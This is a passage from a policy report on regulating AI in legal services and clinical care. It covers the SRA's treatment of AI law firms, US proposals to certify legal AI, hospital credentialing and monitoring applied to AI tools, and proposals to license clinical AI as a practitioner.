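An SRA spokesperson told Thomas that the regulator authorised LawFairy "in the same way we authorise any law firm". Examining the organisation and its controls makes sense for most firms, because the solicitors who do the work have already passed exams and trained under supervision. At Garfield and LawFairy, software does much of that work, and Young's qualifications, though good evidence that he can draft a claim, are no evidence that a language model can.

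### The 2026 warning notice

In August 2026 the SRA issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026). According to the Law Gazette, the regulator had received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026. The notice mainly covers false information in court documents, such as invented cases, and solicitors who put clients' confidential information into public chatbots.

The SRA holds that AI has no legal personality, so the solicitor remains accountable for the work however she prepared it. Relying on an AI's output is no defence for giving a court false citations. A supervisor may also be in breach if a junior colleague's false citations reach a court without adequate review.

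The notice leaves firms to decide how much checking is enough. It calls for human oversight and a "proportionate, risk-based approach", which might well permit sampling. It reminds solicitors that they must ensure the individuals they manage are competent, but cites no matching duty to establish that software is competent. Firms must provide a competent service overall, but can choose their own evidence that they do.

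### Garfield compared with a trainee

| | Trainee solicitor | Garfield |
|---|---|---|
| Who observes the work? | A supervising solicitor, who remains accountable for it | Young and other lawyers check documents, and clients approve each step |
| What does the firm record? | Her experience, which a solicitor confirms, and her work on each file | Every step that users take in the system |
| What would end the permission? | Her supervisor can take her off a case at once, and she can't qualify if she fails the central exam | The SRA can withdraw the licence if the firm breaks its rules, but has published no error rate that would trigger this |
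| Does an outside examiner grade the work? | Yes, but on set exam tasks, not her work for clients | The SRA has announced no such grading |

Long told the American Arbitration Association that Garfield tracks every user's route through a claim. Few law firms could track a trainee's work this closely. Garfield also checks in with the SRA every quarter and gives it reports on these routes. An outside examiner could learn a lot from the logs.

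Garfield's weakness is that its observers aren't independent. Young checked the documents at launch, and he is also the firm's chief executive, head of legal practice and head of finance. Supervisors can be too generous to trainees they like, and Young has the added conflict of running the business whose work he is judging. Oregon's bar examiners grade candidates' real work for clients without knowing whose it is, and the SRA could have outside lawyers grade Garfield's drafts in the same way.

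### American proposals

Most American states allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice. A company that offered Garfield's service there could face a lawsuit or prosecution for the unauthorised practice of law. In its 2025 paper *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions*, the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) gives states three options for changing this.

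Under the first, a company would register its legal AI tool, tell users that it isn't a lawyer, test its accuracy regularly and give users a way to report errors. It couldn't disclaim liability, and the regulator could audit it. However, the proposed rule sets no minimum accuracy, and the company would attest to its own compliance. The rule also exempts general-purpose chatbots, which many people already use for legal questions.

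The second option is a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies that report data to the regulator offer services that would otherwise break the rules. Utah's Supreme Court has run one for legal services since 2020, separately from the state office behind the prescription pilot. Companies can be suspended if there is evidence that they harm consumers. NCSC cites a five-year analysis that found little such evidence, but as of August 2025 no participant had used advanced generative AI to provide services, so the sandbox provides almost no evidence about systems like Garfield. NCSC adds that supervision is expensive for regulators and that companies hesitate to build a service that may have to close when the sandbox ends.

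The third option is to punish only people who falsely present themselves as lawyers. Companies could then sell AI legal help outside court without any test, and consumers would have to rely on lawsuits, consumer protection law and the companies' reputations.

*Certifying Legal AI Assistants for Unrepresented Litigants* (Bonardi and Branting, 2024) proposes testing the AI assistant itself. A regulator, or a certifier it appoints, would choose a public set of test questions and a minimum score for each legal task, such as identifying a remedy or drafting a court document. The assistant would have to work out which task a question involves, and decline if it wasn't certified for that task. After certification, the regulator or certifier would monitor the assistant's performance, and the company providing it would report when users' questions no longer resembled the test questions.

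To set the minimum score, they weigh the average benefit of correct advice, A, against the average cost of incorrect advice, B. If α is the share of advice that is correct, certification does more good than harm when

α × A > (1 − α) × B

This is the same as requiring α to be more than B ÷ (A + B). If the harm from bad advice is twice the benefit of good advice, the system must be right more than 67% of the time. If the harm is nine times the benefit, it must be right more than 90% of the time.

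To use the formula, the regulator must state how bad an error is, which the SRA has not done publicly. But the formula counts only the user's gains and losses, so it leaves out the harm to the debtor if Garfield demands too much money. Separate scores for each task can also hide how often a whole case goes wrong. Bonardi and Branting list six tasks involved in helping a litigant, and a system that gets each one right 95% of the time will get all six right in only about 74% of cases, if the errors are independent.

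The suggested score for drafting is Bleu, which measures how closely a text matches a reference text, with an illustrative minimum of 85%. But a demand letter could easily pass with a serious error, such as asking for £7,000 instead of £700, if the rest matched the reference word for word.

### Certifying the system or holding the lawyer responsible

The best argument for certification is that many people who use legal AI have no lawyer. An Oxford doctoral student with no legal training used AI to win a claim against the energy company SSE over a defunct meter, as Rose reported in *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* (2026). The SRA's rules on solicitors' responsibility do not protect someone in his position. Certification would also examine the AI system that does the work, and a single assessment could protect everyone who uses the version assessed.

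One argument against certifying an AI system is that the company may replace the certified version within a month, whereas a solicitor remains responsible for whatever she sends out. She is insured against mistakes but could lose her licence over them, so she has good reason to test her tools. If the regulator certified the system, she might check it less and blame the certificate when something went wrong.

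For a firm like Garfield, the SRA is right to start by holding the solicitor responsible, since somebody has to compensate the client for a mistake even if the AI did well on a test. But responsibility deters careless work only if people find the mistakes, so the SRA should also require independent grading before Young moves to checking only a sample of the AI's work. Certifying the AI matters more for people without lawyers, and certification should preferably be based on whole simulated cases as well as separate test questions.

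### Approvals and errors

Garfield's clients can check some things better than a lawyer could. Long gave the example of the system taking a company number from an invoice and assuming that it belonged to the user, who can see at once if that is wrong. Taquidir was also the right person to check what her own witness statement said about an oral agreement. But a plumber who approves a reply to a counterclaim may not know whether it omits the best legal argument. The client's approval is a better check when the client is itself a law firm, as many of Garfield's are.

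Clients may also check AI's work less carefully as they get used to it. *Regulating AI in the Delivery of Consumer-Facing Legal Services* (Bednarz and Byram, 2025) describes research by Margaret Hagan of Stanford in which people trusted AI more after using it for a legal problem, and some relied on its answer completely. Hagan studied general tools from Google and OpenAI, but a client who has approved several sensible letters from Garfield could easily approve the next one without reading it.

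The mistakes that reach the SRA are probably the easiest to spot. A judge who can't find a cited case knows something is wrong, and several of the reports behind the warning notice came from senior judges. Garfield can't propose case law, so its mistakes are more likely to concern sums, dates and missing arguments. Many debtors will never challenge those mistakes. NCSC notes that in American debt collection cases, up to 95% of judgments are by default, typically because the debtor didn't respond. A debtor in England who pays an inflated bill to avoid going to court won't report an error either.

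Mistakes are even harder to find when Garfield wrongly tells a business that it has no claim, because the business may write off the debt. An outside examiner should therefore sample the claims that Garfield advised against and the bills that debtors paid without complaint, as well as the cases that went to court.

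## Hospital credentialing, privileging and continuing review

The SRA licenses law firms but leaves each firm to decide who does each piece of work. American hospitals formally decide which kinds of procedure each doctor may perform, and they keep reviewing that decision for as long as she works there. They could use the same process to decide what an AI system may do on their wards.

### How a hospital admits a surgeon

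When a newly trained vascular surgeon applies to a hospital, the hospital begins with credentialing. It checks her photo ID, then contacts her medical school, residency programme and the state licensing board directly, because some applicants have used fake certificates and invented experience (StatPearls' *Credentialing*, 2022). It also queries the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice cases, lost privileges and suspended licences.

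She then asks for specific privileges, such as repairing abdominal aortic aneurysms. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, sets out what a hospital must consider. Its *Prepublication Standards* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, list criteria that include her licence, relevant training, physical ability to do the procedure, recommendations from peers or teachers, and any data from other hospitals where she has privileges. A committee of doctors reviews her file, and the hospital's governing body makes the final decision. Other departments need to know the result. In an example from StatPearls, a general surgeon phones the operating room in the middle of the night and wants to repair an aneurysm, and the nurse has to find out whether the surgeon has that privilege.

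Focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE) starts when the hospital grants a privilege. Every new privilege requires it, whatever the doctor's experience, board certification or reputation (Vargas, 2026, *Joint Commission Update 2026*). For a new vascular surgeon, StatPearls gives a range of 5 to 15 cases with a proctor. Her hospital might have a senior surgeon watch her perform ten aneurysm repairs and assess her choice of patients, technique and aftercare. The hospital should decide beforehand what happens if she does badly, including whether she can still assist at operations. If the only other vascular surgeon in town competes with her for patients, the hospital can bring in a proctor from elsewhere.

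The hospital then begins ongoing professional practice evaluation (OPPE), regularly reviewing data on her work. The Joint Commission (2023) requires each department to choose the data, subject to the medical staff's approval, and the hospital to use the results in deciding whether to continue, limit or revoke privileges. The Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025) renumbered these rules for 2026 but introduced "no new concepts". Privileges expire after at most three years unless the hospital renews them, according to the Joint Commission's *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide*. If someone questions her work in the meantime, the hospital can put her back on FPPE. It can also suspend her, and she can appeal.

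### How well OPPE finds poor doctors

Hardly anyone seems to have measured how often OPPE catches a poor doctor, but accreditation surveys show that many hospitals run it badly. Vargas reports that three of the four most common findings about medical staff in 2025 concerned OPPE. Some hospitals judged anaesthetists, psychiatrists and radiologists on the same generic data, such as completed records and readmission rates. Others relied on a department chief's opinion, or reviewed doctors every two years when their own policy required it every six months. The Joint Commission (2024) also noted hospitals that apparently kept data only on problems, so a doctor with no recorded problems had an empty file.

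Even a well-run programme can measure the wrong things. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* describes one in which each clinical chief chooses measures for their specialty. The programme's general measures include finishing records on time and having no complaints from patients or families, but a surgeon could meet both and still operate carelessly.

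Doctors with few cases are the hardest to judge. Suppose an average surgeon has a serious complication in 5% of operations and a poor surgeon in 10%, and each does 20 operations in the six months between reviews. If the hospital investigates anyone with two or more complications, it will investigate 61% of the poor surgeons but also 26% of the average ones. Few surgeons do 200 of one operation in six months, but if these surgeons did, investigating anyone with 15 or more complications would identify 91% of the poor surgeons and include only 8% of the average ones.

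The Joint Commission lets a hospital supplement its data on doctors who do little work there with data from another Medicare-certified hospital where they hold the same privileges, but the hospital must still collect its own. The outside data help in assessing a surgeon who covers occasional nights, but not one who rarely does a given operation anywhere.

### The same steps for an AI system

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to draft discharge summaries for its general medicine ward. A doctor will read and sign each one.

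| Step | Surgeon | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Photo ID | Proof that the installed version is the one in the test reports |
| Training and licence | Confirmation from her schools and the licensing board | Full test reports from whoever ran the tests, and any regulatory clearance |
| Record elsewhere | Data bank and other hospitals | Error data from other hospitals, including one that stopped using it |
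| Privilege | Aneurysm repair | Drafting discharge summaries on one ward |
| FPPE | Ten operations with a proctor | The first 100 drafts, compared with the charts |
| OPPE | Complications and other outcomes | Errors in a random sample each month |

Checking original sources matters as much for software as for diplomas. The hospital should get the vendor's full customer list and choose for itself which hospitals to phone. It should look up any clearance in the Food and Drug Administration's database and check what use it covers. A tool that only drafts documents may not need clearance at all, so the hospital can infer little about its quality from a lack of clearance.

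A hospital can validate an AI system locally by testing it on past patients' records before using it in care, which it can't do with a surgeon. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the example of a sepsis prediction model from Epic, an electronic health records company. When outside researchers tested the model, it scored 0.63 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, far below its advertised performance.

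A model's performance can also change after deployment. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose score on the same scale ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of its first 19 weeks. Some of that variation may have been chance, but a hospital that tested the model only once could have got either figure.

The privilege should cover one task. The same review cites a voice system that completed 94% of questions about daily activities but fewer than 10% of questions about treatment, so permission to "interview patients" would have been far too broad. Hospitals already divide doctors' work quite finely. The hospital in *One-Size-Fits All* grants telemedicine as a separate privilege, and a division head reviews a set number of each doctor's remote visits before routine review begins. The AI system's privilege could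 read:

> This privilege allows the system to draft discharge summaries for adults going home from the general medicine ward. A ward doctor reads, corrects and signs each summary before anyone else receives it. The system cannot change the medication list in the record. The privilege excludes patients who die, transfer to another hospital or leave against medical advice. It covers only the model, prompt, settings and data connections listed in the hospital's register. The responsible doctor is the ward's medical director. The privilege expires after twelve months or when any part of the registered version changes, whichever comes first.

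The hospital can build most of these limits into its software. For example, the record system can hide the drafting button on wards where drafting isn't permitted, so staff don't have to phone at night to check.

### A monitoring plan with thresholds

For FPPE, a doctor and a pharmacist check the first 100 drafts against the patients' charts before the ward doctors edit the drafts. The hospital doesn't exempt a vendor because of its reputation, just as it doesn't exempt a surgeon. Suppose 5% of the drafts contain a medication error, the same rate as in the local validation, and none of the errors is serious. An error is serious if both reviewers think it could put the patient back in hospital.

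The ward discharges about 400 patients a month. For OPPE, the reviewers check 60 random drafts, and a committee meets monthly to compare the results with these thresholds:

| Measure | Start a focused review | Suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Medication errors in the 60 drafts (3 expected) | 7 or more | 12 or more |
| Serious errors | 1 caught before signing | 2 in a month, or 1 that reached a patient |
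| Drafts that doctors discard (normally 4%) | Over 8% | Over 20% |
| Patients the system hands back to a doctor (normally 6%) | Under 3% or over 12% | Over 30% |
| Drafts for excluded patients | 1 | 3 |
| Version differs from the register | | Immediately |
| Monthly review not done | 5 working days late | 10 working days late |

The last row is there because hospitals often fail to do OPPE at all. Without that row, the system would stay in use however long the committee postponed its meeting.

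If the true rate of medication errors stays at 5%, the sample will contain seven or more by chance in about 3% of months, or once every three years, which is a tolerable number of false alarms. If the rate doubles to 10%, the sample has only a 39% chance of reaching seven in any one month and a 78% chance of doing so within three. The hospital should therefore also have ordinary software compare the medicines in all 400 drafts with the pharmacy's list. The pharmacist can then check the mismatches, some of which won't be errors because a doctor stopped a drug that morning.

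Suppose that in March the random sample contains eight medication errors, none of them serious. The committee reads all eight and sees that six omit a drug that a doctor started on the patient's last day. It finds the cause in the log, which records that on 3 March the hospital's IT department began sending pharmacy data to the system overnight instead of hourly. The version check missed the change because the register listed which records the system could read but not how often they refreshed.

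The committee restricts the privilege that afternoon, so the system can't draft a summary for anyone whose prescriptions changed in the past day. Staff search every draft since 3 March and find 37 with the same omission. Doctors had corrected 33 before signing. The hospital phones the other four patients, none of whom has come to harm, and sends their family doctors a corrected list. Once the hourly updates resume, the reviewers check another 100 drafts before they lift the restriction.

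The hospital's safety reports should also include the 33 corrected summaries. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) notes in a white paper that AI safety events can include near misses and declining performance as well as harm. If the hospital counted only the four summaries that were sent out with errors, it would miss all but about a ninth of the faulty summaries.

Some problems can't wait for a monthly meeting. The Joint Commission requires a hospital's bylaws to say when it will suspend a doctor automatically and when summarily. For the AI system, a changed version could trigger automatic suspension, and the senior doctor on duty could have the authority to switch the system off if a patient is in danger. When a hospital suspends one doctor, her colleagues can usually cover for her, but when it suspends the system, the ward has to write all 400 summaries a month by hand.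 If the ward has cut staff since adopting the system, it will be reluctant to switch it off.

### What hospitals do now

In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published voluntary guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. They advise hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, whether they checked it for bias, and whether they will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. After deployment, hospitals should check a tool more often if it influences clinical decisions than if it helps with paperwork. Vendors and hospitals should also agree on how to communicate updates, since an update may call for an unplanned check.

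This is sensible advice, and much of it resembles credentialing and OPPE. But it sets no error rates, sample sizes or intervals, so a hospital could follow it and still check very little. Sorting tools by risk is also hard, because even paperwork such as a discharge summary can affect what a family doctor prescribes.

CHAI followed up with more detailed playbooks in June 2026, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification the same month, as Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) reported. The certification covers a hospital's governance, monitoring and training. It doesn't certify any AI product, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A certificate is therefore evidence that the hospital has a process for checking its tools, but the hospital still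 has to decide whether each tool is good enough. As of April, the Joint Commission had not added the guidance to its accreditation requirements, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026).

The best figures on actual practice come from before the guidance. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2024 survey that 2,174 hospitals answered. Hospitals that used predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of readmission, reported these checks on their own data:

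| Check | Hospitals that did it for most or all models |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% |
| Bias | 53% |
| Monitoring after deployment | 53% |
| All three | 47% |
| None of the three | 33% |

These are the hospitals' own accounts, and "monitoring" could mean anything from a monthly chart review to a glance at a dashboard. The questions about checks didn't cover generative AI, which is harder to check because a summary can be wrong in many more ways than a risk score. Of the hospitals that did none of the three checks for most of their predictive models, 28% were already using generative AI in their record systems. Practice may have improved since 2024, but a third of hospitals had much to improve.

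### Where the comparison with doctors breaks down

Periodic reviews may detect a decline in a surgeon's skill that takes months or years, but a vendor's update can make the last review of an AI system out of date overnight. The plan therefore checks the system's version continuously and counts errors monthly.

Hospitals also have no equivalent of the National Practitioner Data Bank that they must query before installing an AI system, and no standard place to look up a product's failures. Raj Ratwani, who runs a patient safety research centre at the health system MedStar, called the number of errors and potential safety problems with new AI tools "staggering" in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). The 2025 guidance recommends that hospitals voluntarily report AI-related events to an independent body that hides their identity, and mentions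 a registry that CHAI was planning. Hiding the hospital's name should encourage reports, but the registry would still need to publish the product's name and version so that a hospital that suspended its summary system could warn another that was about to buy it.

Peer review is also hard to apply to an AI system, because it has no real peers. A surgeon's peers have done the same operation and know which mistakes a competent surgeon can make on a bad day. Doctors can judge an AI system's summaries, but they don't know which of its errors are typical, and a second model may miss the same errors. When a hospital has no suitable peer for a doctor, it can send her cases to an outside reviewer. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent may be a reviewer at another hospital who has already seen how the same product goes wrong.

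A doctor on FPPE knows that her career may be at stake, which gives her a reason to take more care but can also make her avoid difficult patients. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* describes a survey of about 120 physicians in which 57% linked the process to avoiding complex cases. People with grievances may have been especially likely to respond, so the true figure could be much lower.

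The threat of suspension can influence the software's vendor, though not the software itself. The hospital's contract could stop payments during a suspension and require the vendor to tell its other customers about the fault. The vendor might then behave like the worried physicians and tune the system to hand back more of the complicated patients so that its error rate falls. The plan tracks handbacks partly to catch this.

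All of this takes staff time. At 15 minutes a draft, reviewing the monthly sample alone takes 15 hours, and doing the same for ten such tools would fill nearly all of one person's working month. About half of the hospitals in the survey by Everson and colleagues had fewer than 100 beds. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* argues that small hospitals are more likely to buy ready-made tools and trust the vendor's assurances, and *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that rural hospitals evaluate their models less often than well-resourced health systems do.

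Under the rules for telemedicine, a small hospital whose patients see a specialist by video can rely on the credentialing and privileging decisions of the specialist's hospital. The two hospitals sign an agreement, the specialist's hospital keeps its list of her privileges up to date, and the small hospital reports any complaints or harm to patients. A group of small hospitals could share the work of evaluating a summary system in the same way, by relying on a university hospital's validation and sending that hospital their error reports.

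The specialist on screen is the same person at every hospital, but the AI system will read different records at each one. Each small hospital would therefore still need to check perhaps 60 drafts against its own charts before using the system, and again after every update. Each check would take one pharmacist two days, which even a 40-bed hospital could probably manage.

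## Proposals to license clinical AI as a practitioner

Several groups want governments to license clinical AI much as they license clinicians. An American hospital checks a surgeon's state licence before it considers granting her privileges, but there is no equivalent licence for an AI system. A patient who renews a prescription from home may also be using an AI system that no hospital has reviewed.

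### From exams to a digital licensing board

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) bases its proposal on how the United States licenses doctors and nurse practitioners. According to a summary from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, an AI system would first take "national board examinations" in each skill it is meant to have, then complete a supervised "residency" at an accredited health system. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much supervision. Hospitals would still decide which of those functions to allow on their own wards. The system would retake updated tests every year, and a board would review its patients' outcomes.

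Ideally, that board would be a new federal digital licensing board. It could put a system on probation, order a fix or revoke the licence. It would also publish a database of disciplined models, a resource hospitals now lack. Without a new board, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could assess systems before launch and state medical boards could handle discipline.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan in *JAMA* in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gives the example of an AI system providing primary care in a rural clinic. It would have to score at or above the median for recent human candidates on all three parts of the American medical licensing exam. Clinicians would then review its work on a set number of patients. Its first licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. The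 licence would last a year or two, and a new Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, would run the licensing programme nationally.

The exam would probably exclude very few leading models, since OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96% on similar questions in 2024. Bressman (2026) agrees in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that board-style exams are no longer a meaningful benchmark, and wants tests for invented facts, flattery and unpredictable variation. An evaluator could build these tests from simulated patients and repeated runs.

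Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard proposed a looser version in March 2026. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) reports that they also want exams, supervised practice and periodic recertification, but call the plan "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism". Either the FDA or a public-private review board with the power to certify and decertify tools could run it. The board's membership would matter a good deal, because Patel's employer makes AMIE, which could be one of the first candidates.

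### Device or practitioner

The FDA reviews medical AI as a device. Bressman and colleagues note that it has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks, but a general model can interpret a blood test, suggest a dose and counsel the patient in one conversation. Device review also works best with a single manufacturer, but one company may build a model, another adapt it and a third add a plug-in. Patel and Blumenthal argue that no reviewer could test every interaction with a tool before launch or foresee everything it would do afterwards. An opinion piece in STAT News (2026) calls the device process "structurally unfit" for autonomous systems that keep improving.

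This argument is strongest for an AI system that sees patients for any reason. It is weaker for one that only renews prescriptions, because a reviewer can test a fixed version on a single task. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) think existing rules can handle many single-purpose tools. Their editorial on Bressman's proposal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, adds that any licensing system would probably still need some central review of a model's potential for harm before deployment. The American Medical Association (AMA) has likewise called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI.

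The FDA may already have the authority to regulate services like Doctronic's, which renews prescriptions in Utah. Bressman believes the service meets the agency's definition of a device, but Utah and Doctronic hold that prescribing is medical practice, which states regulate. The FDA has not intervened, and a spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had not authorised any AI chatbot.

That is a complaint about the FDA's willingness to act, and a new board could be just as reluctant. The FDA could test whether device review itself can work by taking one renewal system through it and recording how long each update waits for approval and which faults the reviewers miss. If a fix for a dangerous fault has to wait six months, the supporters of licensing have a good case.

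### Utah's four models

Utah's AI office has asked the state's medical board to help it assess four ways of regulating clinical AI in the long term. The State of Utah slides describe each in a few words. The last column of this table illustrates how each might apply to a system that renews prescriptions.

| Model | Utah's outline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative practice | AI works under a physician's oversight | A named doctor agrees which drugs it may renew and takes the difficult cases |
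| Physician licensure | The FDA evaluates training, the state monitors a "digital residency", and the state licensing division enforces the rules | It renews drugs under supervision until the state lets it work alone |
| Clinical trial framework | Evidence comes from structured, monitored trials | Researchers randomly assign patients to AI or ordinary renewals and compare harms |
| AI lifecycle management | Oversight continues for the life of the model and covers harm, bias and declining performance | The company reports every update and each month's errors |

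Utah could combine these models. For example, a trial could supply the evidence for a licence, and lifecycle management could follow. The phases of the Doctronic pilot already resemble a digital residency, but the FDA did not evaluate the system first. If the FDA stays uninvolved, the residency would have to be both the first serious test and the last. Utah has about 40 new pilot proposals to evaluate, so it may approve many more systems before it settles on a model.

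### The Cicero bill

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe without human sign-off. Bressman wrote in April that it had not left committee. State bills are more detailed, and many follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reports that Iowa House lawmakers advanced one version in March. Neither that bill nor a similar one in Idaho passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), and Cicero posted a revised template in September.

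The August version, the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), licenses the company that runs the AI. A company starts with a provisional licence, normally for two years, and gets a full one if its AI performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". It must carry malpractice insurance, report harm and keep advertising out of the chat. The state may cap the number of patients or require doctors to review a set number of cases, but it doesn't have to require any review, so a fully autonomous system could treat patients from the first day of its provisional licence.

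The state has 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if the application needs an ethics review. If the state misses the deadline, the company gets a provisional licence by swearing that it meets the requirements. That licence lasts for up to 90 days or until the state decides.

Tightening the rules later would be hard. A new benchmark that materially restricts what AI providers may do needs six votes on a nine-member advisory board. Four seats go to people with expertise in fields such as AI, health administration and patient safety, and those four could block a benchmark that every clinician on the board supported. The state would also need substantial evidence of a risk to patients. After 250 renewals without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, but the state would have no recorded error to cite as evidence.

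The bill has two other weaknesses that an evaluator should notice:

- Patients with severe or multiple chronic conditions can use a system despite any limits on its location or patient numbers, if they consent and a doctor supports the request. These patients may be the ones for whom a mistake is most dangerous.
- Companies must keep a copy of every version for two years so that the state can replay a case. But the rule exempts parts the company can't access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model, which may be the part that made the decision.

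Health workers quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, an article from the American union AFT, fear that hospitals would use licensed AI to avoid hiring staff. The Idaho Freedom Foundation objects instead that the Idaho bill would create a new bureaucracy with broad powers over the market. Cicero's Adam Meier attributes most of the opposition to clinicians' economic fears. He may be partly right, but AI companies also stand to make money, and neither side's motives are evidence of whether the systems are safe.

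### What medical boards can regulate

*Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, which the Federation of State Medical Boards adopted in 2024, explains that boards regulate physicians, not their tools. A doctor who follows an AI's advice must be able to give her own reasons for doing so, even if the patient does well. This approach works when a doctor makes the final decision, but if a system renews a prescription alone, the board may have no doctor to question.

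The federation has since begun to look at that problem. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes a group that will draft recommendations, particularly on AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision.

Washington state's medical commission has considered a statement that AI can't hold a licence to practise medicine. The AMA supported the statement, according to its *Aug 28 2026 State Advocacy Update* (2026). The commission's draft policy would also bar AI from diagnosing or prescribing independently.

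Bressman's plan partly avoids this problem by creating a new board, but Rittenberg and colleagues question whether anyone could assemble the necessary expertise. Doctors on a medical board can recognise a dangerous renewal, but may not know how to find its cause in a software log. AI specialists may have the reverse problem. Cicero's bill would bar other licensing boards from regulating AI providers, which would make it harder to combine the two kinds of knowledge.

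### Who pays for a mistake

Public Citizen's letter *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, signed by 11 organisations, objects that no software holds a medical licence or takes on a professional's duties.

Supporters of licensing reply that a company can be held responsible for the software. Under the Cicero bill, patients could sue the company for negligence, and the state could revoke its licence. Bressman and his co-authors would hold the supervising clinician and hospital liable for high-risk or restricted functions, and the developer liable for lower-risk functions that its system performs more independently. Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* adds that clear rules could help create a market for AI insurance.

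Those are good answers to the claim that nobody could be sued, but a developer might escape a revoked licence more easily than a doctor could, by forming a new company around the same model. Cicero's bill requires criminal background checks on major owners, but these might not reveal a revoked licence, since losing one isn't a crime. The bill also caps damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period, except in cases such as gross negligence. Its example of adequate insurance is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, although it calls for insurance to reflect the number of patients. If one fault seriously harmed 20 patients, three large claims could use up the $3 million.

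Opponents of licensing disagree among themselves about liability. Washington's draft policy would hold the doctor fully responsible even if the tool malfunctioned and her employer required her to use it. The AMA objects that this would discourage doctors from using AI, and wants to hold responsible whoever was best placed to know about the risk and prevent the harm. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of an AI tool that flags a thyroid nodule as suspicious when the doctor thinks it is a harmless cyst. The patient may have unnecessary treatment if she accepts the warning, but if she overrides it, she has to justify her decision and takes the blame if the tool was right.

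Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that many states had introduced bills on liability for harm from AI tools, but none had passed when it was published. Investigators could help by sorting harmful incidents according to who could have prevented them. If unannounced model updates caused most of the incidents, making doctors pay would do little to prevent more. Putting all the liability on developers would not address the cause if most incidents came from hospitals' faulty data connections.

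### Evidence before or after launch

Cicero argues that long waits for care already harm patients, and that medicine has always advanced through supervised use. Bressman thinks Utah should have demanded evidence on prescription renewals before Doctronic started, instead of relying largely on the company's assurances. He compares the pilot with the period before the Flexner Report of 1910, which exposed how unevenly American medical schools trained doctors and led to national standards.

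A regulator can get much of this evidence before launch without delaying anyone's care. It could have the system make recommendations on 3,000 real renewal requests while doctors handle the requests as usual and nobody acts on the recommendations. Independent doctors would then review the recommendations. This wouldn't show how patients respond to the system or whether supervisors become careless, so the regulator would still need a supervised launch.

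Regulators could decide how much evidence to require before live use by comparing error rates from such silent trials with those from the first few thousand live cases. If the rates usually match, regulators could require most of the evidence before live use. They should also count how many patients run out of medicine while waiting for a renewal, because Cicero says delay would prolong this harm.

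The two sides also disagree about whether supervision should ever end. In June, AMA delegates adopted a policy that doctors must direct the use of AI, according to Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), and asked for a study of licensing autonomous systems. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes a *JAMA* article co-written by Emanuel that predicts superior autonomous AI will be ready for some medical work by 2030 and warns that human oversight may make outcomes worse. A trial could test the effect of oversight by comparing doctors alone, AI alone and doctors reviewing AI's decisions on the same kind of work. The results could easily differ between renewing allergy tablets and assessing chest pain.

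The AMA's position may leave some room for change. In October, Bruce (2026) reported that the association had published a framework with four questions to guide liability and licensure (*AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*).

### A licence for a model or for one use

Bressman proposes that a developer get a licence for the base model, with a list of permitted functions (Trang, 2025, *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?*). Bergman would license a model for a defined role in a particular setting, because he thinks the clinical risk arises where people use the model.

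Bergman's approach fits the evidence better. The hospital whose pharmacy data arrived a day late would have had the same faulty discharge summaries however good the base model was. But licensing every use could overwhelm a regulator. If 2,000 hospitals each used AI for five tasks, the regulator would have 10,000 licences to renew every year or two. Bressman instead proposes licensing the model centrally and having hospitals check it locally, which is practical only if hospitals do the checks.

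The Cicero bill would let a company with a full licence in one state skip the provisional period in another, unless the second state found a problem such as weaker safety rules or a disciplinary case. This assumes the company's AI will work about as well with different patients and records. Researchers could test the assumption by giving the same 500 simulated patients to one model at ten clinics, each with its own prompt and data connections. A single licence could cover all ten clinics if their serious error rates are nearly equal, but each clinic needs its own approval if one's rate is ten times another's.

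### What patients would take a licence to mean

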